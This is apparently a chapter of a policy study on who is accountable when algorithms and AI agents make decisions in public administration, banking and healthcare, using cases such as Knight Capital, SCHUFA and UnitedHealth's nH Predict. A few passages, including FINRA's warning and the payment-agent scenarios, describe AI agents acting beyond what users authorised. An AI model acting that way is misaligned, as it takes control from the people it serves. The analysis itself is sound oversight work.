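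Parliament, government and the courts had all accepted the same harsh approach, so each was a weak check on the others. The case fits the realist view of organisations better than Robodebt does, because many tax officials applied the law as the highest court understood it, and the combined result was much worse than most of their individual faults.

Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021 (DutchNews, 2023). His party won the most seats in the election two months later, and he became prime minister again. Prosecutors declined to charge the tax authority, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity from prosecution for such acts. The state paid compensation, but no criminal court judged anyone's conduct.

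### The Arkansas home-care formula

In 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care disabled people needed. Instead, a formula sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire, and each group received a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours a week and would now get 32.

Legal aid lawyers sued, and the case exposed mistakes in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. In 2018 a state judge ordered officials to stop using the formula because they had adopted it without properly notifying the public, so he did not need to decide how many hours anyone should receive. The lawsuit succeeded partly because the state had replaced the nurses' discretion with one rule that a court could examine. Many separate decisions by nurses would have been much harder to challenge.

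### Who may lawfully decide

Statutes often give a power to "the minister", who cannot personally consider every case. English law deals with this through the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case. Wartime officials had requisitioned a food company's factory, and the company argued that the ministerial body named in the regulations had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal held that a decision made by an official with the minister's authority is legally the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision and for choosing a suitable official.

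The principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the former Sinn Féin leader Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because the minister had not personally considered his detention, as the law required.

A ministry might argue that the reasoning in Carltona extends to AI agents, because the minister cannot check every claim herself and can answer to parliament for choosing an AI agent just as she can for choosing a caseworker. But Carltona concerned officials who could consider a case and be disciplined by their superiors. An AI agent holds no office, and a court might well decide that the minister has acquired a tool rather than authorised a decision-maker.

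The Federal Court of Australia faced a related problem in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax official entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that seemed to offer to settle a taxpayer's debt for about A$839,000. He paid, and the tax office then said that he still owed interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter had not cancelled the interest, because a legal decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. They found that nobody had decided to cancel the interest, so the taxpayer had no decision to rely on.

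The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought that the law had to adapt to automation. He reasoned that if a decision always needs a mental process, much of automated government might involve no decisions. His argument is strong, because the taxpayer could not tell from the letter what anyone had been thinking, and the tax office had chosen to use the template. If a court took the same approach to the cleaner's suspension, the ministry could argue that nobody had made a decision she could appeal.

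Parliaments can state in law that a computer's decision counts as an official's. Australia's social security law lets the head of the department arrange for a program to make decisions and treats them as the head's own. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. A claimant can then appeal the decision as if a person had made it.

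Such laws settle whose decision it is, but they do not make the decision good or lawful. Australia already had its provision when Robodebt began, and the provision could not make debts lawful when the department had calculated them by the wrong method. Lawmakers also wrote these laws with fixed programs in mind. When a statute calls for judgement, such as whether stopping a benefit would cause "undue hardship", treating an AI agent's answer as the department head's own means that nobody may have considered the hardship. Lawmakers could reasonably allow this when an agent restores payments and forbid it when an agent suspends them.

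### Canada's impact levels and Australia's reforms

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to most federal departments whose software makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels.

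| Level | Expected effects | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may |
| III | High, continuing and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

The directive also requires departments to tell people about the automation, explain decisions and give them a way to challenge the result. Its best feature is that, before a department starts using the system, it must consider whether it can undo an error. The benefits office would have had to think about eviction before its agent suspended anyone's benefits.

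However, departments answer the questionnaire about their own systems, and a small difference in the score can change which safeguards apply. Scores above 50% put a system at level III. A department that scores well enough on measures to reduce risk gets a 15% deduction, so a system that starts at 52% falls to level II and no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The measures may well justify the lower level, but a department in a hurry has a reason to overstate them. At levels III and IV, the main protection is the person who makes the final decision, who may miss most of the errors if she has thirty seconds for each file.

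In November 2023 the Australian government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 published recommendations of the Royal Commission into Robodebt. One was for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which agencies would explain their automation in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on the framework a year later.

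Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. Its president can send cases that raise wider issues to a special panel, and a restored advisory council can look for problems across government. Both measures respond to the agency's repeated losses in cases about income averaging, which had not led it to change its method. But the tribunal still depends on agencies to act on what it finds.

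From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies if they use personal information in computer programs that make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The cleaner could learn from such a policy that the office uses a program of this kind, but not that the program had misread her back pay.

### The United Arab Emirates' two-year plan

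In April 2026 the government of the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The prime minister described this as a move to "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government expects lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. It will assess ministers and senior officials partly on how quickly they adopt the technology.

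In May the cabinet told each ministry to form a team under its minister and approved a first list of services, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. It also began a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. In November it approved a strategy that adds a target of cutting the time government operations take by at least half, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. Another target is to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, which means little without the current error rate.

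The UAE government plans to launch Mira, an AI agent through which people can use many public services, in March 2027. It will begin with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). People will be able to ask for what they need in their own language, which could help a migrant worker who would otherwise have to pay someone to fill in a form.

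WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) collects results from around the country:

- Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews some licences and medical appointments automatically, and handles 95% of requests "using AI".
- The emirate of Ajman renewed a trade licence with agentic AI in July, which it calls the country's first such transaction.
- Dubai's electricity and water authority says that it made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in less than 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 rely on the same system for reconciling payments.

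These government figures measure how much has been automated, but not how often the systems make mistakes or how many people get a mistake corrected. Most of the services also give people something they want. Under a national design guide, agencies should obtain customers' consent before an agent acts. This works well for renewing a licence but cannot protect someone whose benefit the state wants to stop. If the Emirates extend AI agents from renewals to refusals and penalties, they will need other safeguards.

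Judging ministers on speed is the riskiest part of the plan. Automating simple renewals first is a sensible way to meet such a target, but a minister can also meet it by unwisely shortening the tests. Ministers also answer mainly to the cabinet and the rulers, because the country's Federal National Council is largely advisory and cannot remove them. A minister who delays an unsafe system may therefore have to explain the delay to his superiors, while one who launches it does not risk removal by an elected parliament.

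The OECD's working group of officials is more cautious and worries that agentic AI is outpacing the arrangements for governing it. With a two-year deadline, a ministry has little time to find out whether it has set the right limits for its agents.

### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. He said it would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free", Dawn reported. Diella had begun as an assistant on the government's website. In a recorded speech to parliament, its avatar claimed to have no personal ambitions or interests. Supporters make roughly the same argument, since procurement has long been a source of corruption in Albania and software has no motive to take bribes.

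A year later, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the head of the procurement agency described the project as "still in development" and said staff had only just finished its technical specifications. Rama's promise therefore cannot yet be judged by results.

Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella. They allege that its managers rigged tenders for a criminal group, and its director is under house arrest. Nobody has found signs that anyone misused Diella itself. If the allegations are true, they expose the weakness in the supporters' argument, because even if a machine cannot take a bribe, the people who write its criteria and choose its data can. Bidders may also trust the result more because a machine produced it. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital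 expert in Tirana, told the news agency EFE that an AI system is only as reliable as the people who manage it. He considers Diella little more than a promotional tool for the government.

In October 2026, the Constitutional Court rejected a request from 39 opposition members of parliament to annul parts of the decrees behind Diella's appointment. It held that the decrees contained no general rules that it could review on such a request, and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

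According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found that Diella is a platform without legal personality and not a member of the cabinet. It also found that an AI system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official, and that the official or body with that power remains responsible for whatever they do through the system. The court called for a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data.

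This is close to the reasoning behind Carltona, because the power stays where the law put it. It also rules out the excuse that "Diella decided". But it must still be possible to identify the official responsible for a particular tender, and ABC Color reports that the government never named a person who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the decrees make the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the system. That does not settle who would answer if it ranked the wrong bid first.

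In November Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which would handle a range of procurement processes. He also said losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). That would be a real improvement on a closed system. Companies that have lost a large contract can afford to pay someone to read the pages, but a claimant who has lost a month's benefit usually cannot.

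## Finance

Financial regulators care a great deal about who runs a bank and how it calculates its risks, although a bank does not need a statute behind each loan as a ministry does behind each benefit decision. They have developed two ways of assigning responsibility. British regulators are best known for requiring a senior manager to be named in advance for each part of the business, and American bank regulators for setting out how a bank should test and monitor the models it relies on.

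### A manager named in advance

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. A regulator must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of her responsibilities. The firm must certify every year that other staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs, and conduct rules apply to nearly everyone at the firm.

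If something goes wrong, the regulator can penalise a senior manager under the regime's "duty of responsibility" if it shows that

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. she was responsible for managing the activity in which it did so;
3. she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

Parliament first passed a rule requiring managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the rule took effect.

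Suppose the cleaner, now behind with her rent, asks a British bank for a loan. The bank's AI agent misreads her back pay, just as the benefits office's agent did, and lends her £4,000 that she cannot afford to repay. Lenders have to check that borrowers can afford the repayments, so the bank has probably broken a rule. The head of lending was responsible for that activity, and the case now depends on the third condition.

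If staff told the manager in March that the agent confused back pay with wages, and she let it keep lending until June, she would have little defence. If she required tests on people with irregular incomes, capped what the agent could lend without a loan officer, and had someone follow up missed repayments, she probably did enough, even though the agent still misread one odd statement. The cleaner can complain to the bank in either case, because the bank's duties to the cleaner do not depend on whether the manager was at fault.

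Another conduct rule requires a senior manager who delegates to take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and to oversee the work effectively. An AI agent is not a person, so the head of lending probably cannot satisfy this rule by choosing a good agent and will need a human subordinate to run it and report to her.

Blaming the supplier is unlikely to help her either. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, later fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its outsourcing properly, including by checking that the supplier was ready to run the platform. TSB itself paid £48.65 million in fines.

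### Testing the model

In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on models, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. A model here is a method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. SR 11-7 warned that a model can be wrong, and that people can use a sound model for something it was not built to do.

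Banks were to manage both risks through validation, monitoring and challenge. Suppose a model estimates that people like the cleaner have a 4% chance of default. Validators examine whether its design makes sense, such as how it treats irregular wages, and compare its estimates with what borrowers actually did. Monitoring continues after the bank starts using the model. If 9% of the group default, the bank has to adjust or replace the model. "Effective challenge" means criticism from people who have the expertise to find the faults, the independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. A validator whose bonus depends on the number of new loans lacks that independence, even if she has the expertise.

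On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The attached text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge, but it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

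It also leaves out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank must work out its own controls for these. The model that estimates the cleaner's chance of default is covered, but an AI agent that reads the estimate, questions her and makes the loan is not. An opinion article in American Banker objected that this left bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves. The agencies promised in the accompanying bulletin, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

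The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term. The OCC (2026) tells examiners to consider what could happen if an agent fails or is misused, rather than how advanced it is. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the framework's four tiers, which range from tools under human control with no exposed customer data to systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money. Payment agents and real-time credit decisions may get closer attention, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

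Agents are harder to validate than credit scores. A validator can compare an estimated default rate of 4% with actual defaults, but an agent produces a series of actions and may not repeat them on the next run or after an update. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the framework covers this limitation of testing a system at a single point in time. It also addresses whether the people overseeing an agent have the information, authority and practical ability to step in.

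The framework creates no new requirements, and it does not bind the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervise other banks. US examiners are still asking about agents. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every examination, and banks had to say who could step in when a system failed. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that in October all three agencies were asking what stops agents from exceeding their authority and how banks can shut agents down. A bank that has no answer has not broken a rule on AI agents, because the agencies' model guidance contains none.

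### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an ordinary software error. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the events of that morning. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

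Knight had written new code for the router that sent orders to the exchanges. A technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and nobody checked his work. That server still held old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg, so on the eighth server the signal switched on Power Peg instead. Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere without testing Power Peg again, so Power Peg now kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

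Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight had several safeguards, but it still ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them.

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Automatic e-mails reporting an error, "Power Peg disabled" | 97 went out before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them |
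| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, as these had |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the positions piled up | Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order |
| A screen on which staff watched positions | It did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind in heavy trading |
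| A yearly certificate from the chief executive | It said Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied |

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where they came from. While the router was still trading, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the losses worse.

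Nobody could have approved these trades one by one. The router made about 1,500 a second, and at three seconds each, 4 million approvals would take a person more than 3,300 hours. Watching and stepping in did not work either, because each minute of diagnosis cost Knight about $10 million. People could have helped earlier, since a second technician could have compared the eight servers in a few minutes, and staff had an hour and a half before the opening to read the e-mails.

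A limit set in advance works as fast as the machine. If Knight had blocked all new orders once its unintended positions reached $100 million, the block would have come after about 40 seconds and the loss would have been about $7 million, assuming positions and losses grew evenly. The SEC also suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have been a more precise test. A large broker holds large positions on a normal day, so a limit that is too tight leaves customers' orders unfilled.

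Limits also catch only what somebody thought to measure. A cap on volume could have caught Knight's router, which sent an abnormally large number of orders, but it would not catch an AI agent that makes forty loans a day, each for a normal amount, to borrowers who can't afford them. The bank would find the mistake only by examining the loans or waiting for the missed repayments.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first case under its rule on brokers' access to markets. The rule required automatic controls and a certificate from the chief executive. Knight's chief executive had signed a badly worded certificate in March. Eight senior employees had assured him that Knight complied, and he believed it did. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on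 leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but did not ask what else might send wrong orders.

### Reasons for a refusal

The bank could also have turned the cleaner down. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the bank refuses her, it must give the main specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she did not reach its minimum score is not enough. If the actual reason was irregular income, stating that might be sufficient, and she could then send payslips that explain the back pay.

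The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued two circulars on how a lender's duty to give reasons applies to algorithms. In 2022 it said that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its model is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if the real reason was something else. The circulars' current standing is doubtful, because the CFPB rescinded or withdrew a number of its rules and guidance documents in 2025. Lenders should therefore not treat the circulars as settled policy, but the statute and Regulation B still require them to give reasons.

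Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes to the regulation that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which concerns refusal notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender's neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination if it harmed a protected group more than others. This will make it harder for applicants to use the regulation to challenge a model's overall pattern of decisions, so individual refusal notices matter more. They are a poor substitute, because an applicant who receives the reasons for her own refusal still can't see whom the bank accepted.

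### When one firm scores and another refuses

When a lender refuses someone credit, it has often relied on a score calculated by a credit agency. In the United States, the lender must give the reasons for the refusal even if it bought the score. The EU's Court of Justice considered this division of roles in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had turned a woman down after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also said it merely informed lenders, who made the decisions.

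In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces a credit score, this is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the woman who brought the case after being refused a loan would have been unable to get an explanation from either firm, because the lender had never seen the calculation and SCHUFA could say it had not made the decision to refuse her.

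The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, decided in February 2025, further clarified what the agency must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The agency might meet this duty by telling her how much different data would have changed the result, but not by giving her a complicated formula. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the authority or court, which weighs her right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

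Whether the agency or the lender counts as having made the decision depends on what the applicant needs. Only the agency can explain how it turned her record into a score. If she wants an exception, only the lender can make one, because it decided which scores were too low. The SCHUFA ruling makes the agency answerable for its part, but the lender should remain answerable too, since it chose to rely on the score.

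This becomes more complicated if an AI agent at the lender reads the score, three months of statements and the cleaner's own message, then refuses her. If the agent would have lent to her with a better score and everything else unchanged, there is a good case that the lender drew strongly on the score. If the score made no difference, the agency can fairly say that it did not decide, and the lender has to explain its agent's decision. Running the file again with a different score would help show whether the score mattered, and the Austrian ruling points towards this kind of explanation.

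### Britain, Singapore and the American brokers' regulator

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan special rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. In January 2026 it began a review under Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. According to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*, the FCA asked in the opening paper whether the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for customers, were still fit for purpose.

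In July, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) reported that no firm had argued for changing how the regime assigns accountability, and broadly agreed that the regime still applies. But it describes five roles for people as AI takes on more work: operator, collaborator, "consultant" (where the AI recommends and a person decides), approver and observer. Accountability gets harder to trace as people move towards the observer role, especially when models change and firms depend on outside suppliers. CMS's *The Mills Review* takes this as a sign that the rules may come under strain. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects clarification of how the rules apply to autonomous AI, and examples of good and poor practice, later in 2026. Until then, the head of lending has to guess what counts as reasonable steps for an AI agent.

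Mills worries most about harm that no single firm causes. If many customers' agents use similar models, they could all move savings to the same bank on the same afternoon and cause a run on the other banks. Each agent may be serving its user well, and every bank's senior managers could have taken reasonable steps, so nobody could be blamed under the regime. He wants the FCA to use its own AI tools to watch for such patterns across firms.

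In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover AI agents. They combine the British and American approaches. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI, and firms would keep an inventory of it and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers, discussed agents in its annual oversight report the following month. It warned that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended and take actions that are hard to trace, and it suggested that firms monitor and restrict what agents do. FINRA's ordinary supervision rules apply whatever technology a broker uses.

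### When an agent pays the wrong person

Customers are getting AI agents too. Mills found that one in five British adults is open to AI making financial decisions for them. About 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, though few know that formal routes to redress will not apply. In the United States, lawmakers have cited reports of outside AI agents acting without authority in people's bank accounts, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

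If a bank's own agent moves a customer's money without her consent, the bank normally has to refund her. It is harder to say who bears the loss when the agent is the customer's, such as an AI agent she has asked to pay her rent of £600 each month. Liability under British payment law depends on whether she consented to the payment, but the law was not designed for software that interprets instructions.

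| What the agent does | Who probably bears the loss in Britain |
|---|---|
| Pays £600 to her former landlord | She does, unless he returns it or the agent's supplier compensates her. The bank carried out the instruction it received |
| Pays £6,000, although her bank had agreed to a £700 limit on the agent | The bank, because it let through a payment she had not authorised |
| Pays £6,000, although she had told only the agent about the £700 limit | Unclear. She can say she never consented, and the bank can say the agent used access she had given it |
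| Pays £600 to a criminal who sent it a false rent demand | Possibly the banks, which must repay many victims of such fraud, if deceiving her agent counts as deceiving her |

American law may treat her worse. It generally caps a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer at $50 if she reports it quickly. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if she gave her card or login to the person who made it and had not yet told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. This exception may apply if the agent resembles such a person, and if it is her tool, she arguably made the payment herself. She could lose the money either way, and courts have not yet settled the matter.

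Payment companies are working on better evidence of consent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses signed records of what the user told the agent to buy. Such a record would show whether a tenant had set a limit of £700, but not whether "pay my landlord" meant her old landlord or her new one. A limit that the bank enforces protects her better than one given only to the agent. Knight's $2 million limit failed to protect the firm because its systems did not enforce it.

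### Control, or only someone to blame

A senior manager is a better person to name as responsible than a caseworker or a loan officer. She can delay a launch, pay for tests and switch the agent off, so she is not automatically a moral crumple zone. She also has a reason to ask awkward questions before the agent makes its first loan, because she knows she will have to show that she took reasonable steps. Like Thompson's approach to officials, the regime bases her responsibility on her own contribution and does not excuse the bank.

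It is hard to tell whether the regime works that way. Most firms told the Prudential Regulation Authority in a 2020 evaluation that it had improved behaviour, but they were describing themselves to their regulator. Penalties against individuals remain rare, perhaps because managers take care or because cases are difficult to prove. Fear of a penalty can also lead managers to take steps that look good in the firm's records. The easiest is to have a loan officer approve everything the agent does, but the lending professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a biased AI as readily as a fair one.

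The law named Knight's chief executive and he signed, but his signature did not connect any limits to the router. Likewise, naming the head of lending on the statement of responsibilities gives her control only if she can stop the agent the same day, gets figures on missed repayments that the agent has not selected, and has tested whether its limits actually block a loan. If the bank gives her none of these, the regulator may still find that she should have demanded them, and the bank will be able to blame her while the agent continues to lend.

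## Healthcare

Healthcare organisations delegate two kinds of decision to AI. In coverage decisions, AI helps an insurer or public payer decide whether to pay for a patient's care. In clinical decisions, AI advises on treatment or carries out part of it. A patient who is denied coverage can appeal to the payer or sue it under the insurance contract. A patient harmed by treatment may have a negligence claim against a doctor, a hospital or a manufacturer.

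### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In May 2022 Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth insured him through Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers to cover people on Medicare, its insurance scheme for older and disabled people. His family says that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing-home care although his doctors thought he still needed it, and that they spent about $150,000 on care before he died the next year.

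His estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth. They allege that the companies let an algorithm called nH Predict override doctors' judgements. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says it only helps staff and families plan care.

The patients also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, and nobody outside the company would have checked the other 9,980. Even if these figures are right, they do not show that 90% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

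John Tunheim, a federal judge in Minnesota, allowed part of the case to proceed on 13 February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. He held that federal Medicare law overrode several claims under state law, but not the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. In its plan documents, UnitedHealth said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and it did not mention AI. Tunheim later confirmed that the surviving contract claims cover only breaches of the plans' terms, according to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025).

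The patients may therefore not need to prove that nH Predict was inaccurate, because they could argue that UnitedHealth had promised them a decision by a clinician and used a machine instead. This accountability is narrow because an insurer could avoid such claims in future by rewriting its documents.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the algorithm (Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026)). In May it moved the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026)). UnitedHealth then tried to add a defence that courts may not award damages that would in effect change rates filed with a regulator. The patients objected in August that the deadline for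 new defences had passed a year earlier, and UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September. None of these rulings decides whether the algorithm caused wrongful refusals.

### California's rule on refusals

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to refuse or modify care because it is not medically necessary. Insurers can still use AI to approve requests. This is the same compromise as letting an AI agent continue benefit payments but allowing only a caseworker to stop them.

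The law's supporters included the California Medical Association, whose president said that AI should not replace a doctor's expertise and compassion, according to the California State Senate. Compassion is a better reason to keep the treating doctor than to keep an insurer's reviewer, who normally never meets the patient.

A reviewer can also satisfy the rule without doing much. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of its process. If the figure is right, a doctor still formally made each refusal. The Californian law does little for patients like Lokken, because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage plans. Federal rules separately require those plans to consider each patient's circumstances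 and to have a suitable clinician review medical refusals.

### WISeR contractors and their pay

The US government is itself testing AI in coverage decisions. Its WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. According to the AAMC, an association of American medical schools and teaching hospitals, the model applies to services that Medicare considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes and keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis. It excludes emergency care and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk.

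Six technology companies review the requests with the help of AI, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient. Otherwise, a contractor reviews the claim after treatment but before Medicare pays. A wrongful refusal before treatment can leave the patient in pain, while one afterwards mainly costs the doctor or hospital money.

The contractors receive a share of what Medicare saves. This is unusual because, as the *CMS Payment Model Navigator* points out, many laws on prior authorisation restrict paying reviewers according to their decisions. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains that when a contractor refuses a claim after treatment, the contractor's payment is calculated by taking what Medicare would have paid and applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the contractor's accuracy and speed.

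If the contractor's share comes to 10% after all adjustments, it earns $1,000 by refusing a $10,000 claim and nothing by approving it. The adjustment for accuracy discourages the contractor from refusing valid claims only if it is large enough and CMS finds enough of the wrongful refusals. The clinician who signs each refusal is also a weaker safeguard if her employer earns more when she agrees with a recommendation to refuse.

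WISeR is too new for an evaluation of its effect on patients. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, by the health policy organisation KFF, projected a modest effect in the first year because the services account for a small share of Medicare spending. Savings alone would not show that the model works, since wrongful refusals save money too. CMS would also need to report how many refusals were overturned and what happened to the patients who went without treatment.

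### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing AI that takes a clinical step itself. The state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company, in October 2025 and made it public in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the drug, but not to start a treatment or change a dose.

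The list has about 190 drugs, including common medicines for blood pressure, cholesterol, depression and contraception. It leaves out controlled substances and injections. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and works as follows:

1. The patient proves her identity and sends a photograph of the bottle or label.
2. The AI compares the prescription with a national record of dispensed medicines.
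3. It asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health.
4. It approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

A case goes to a doctor if it is complex, if the information conflicts, if the patient may be having complications, or if the record shows a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient or her pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

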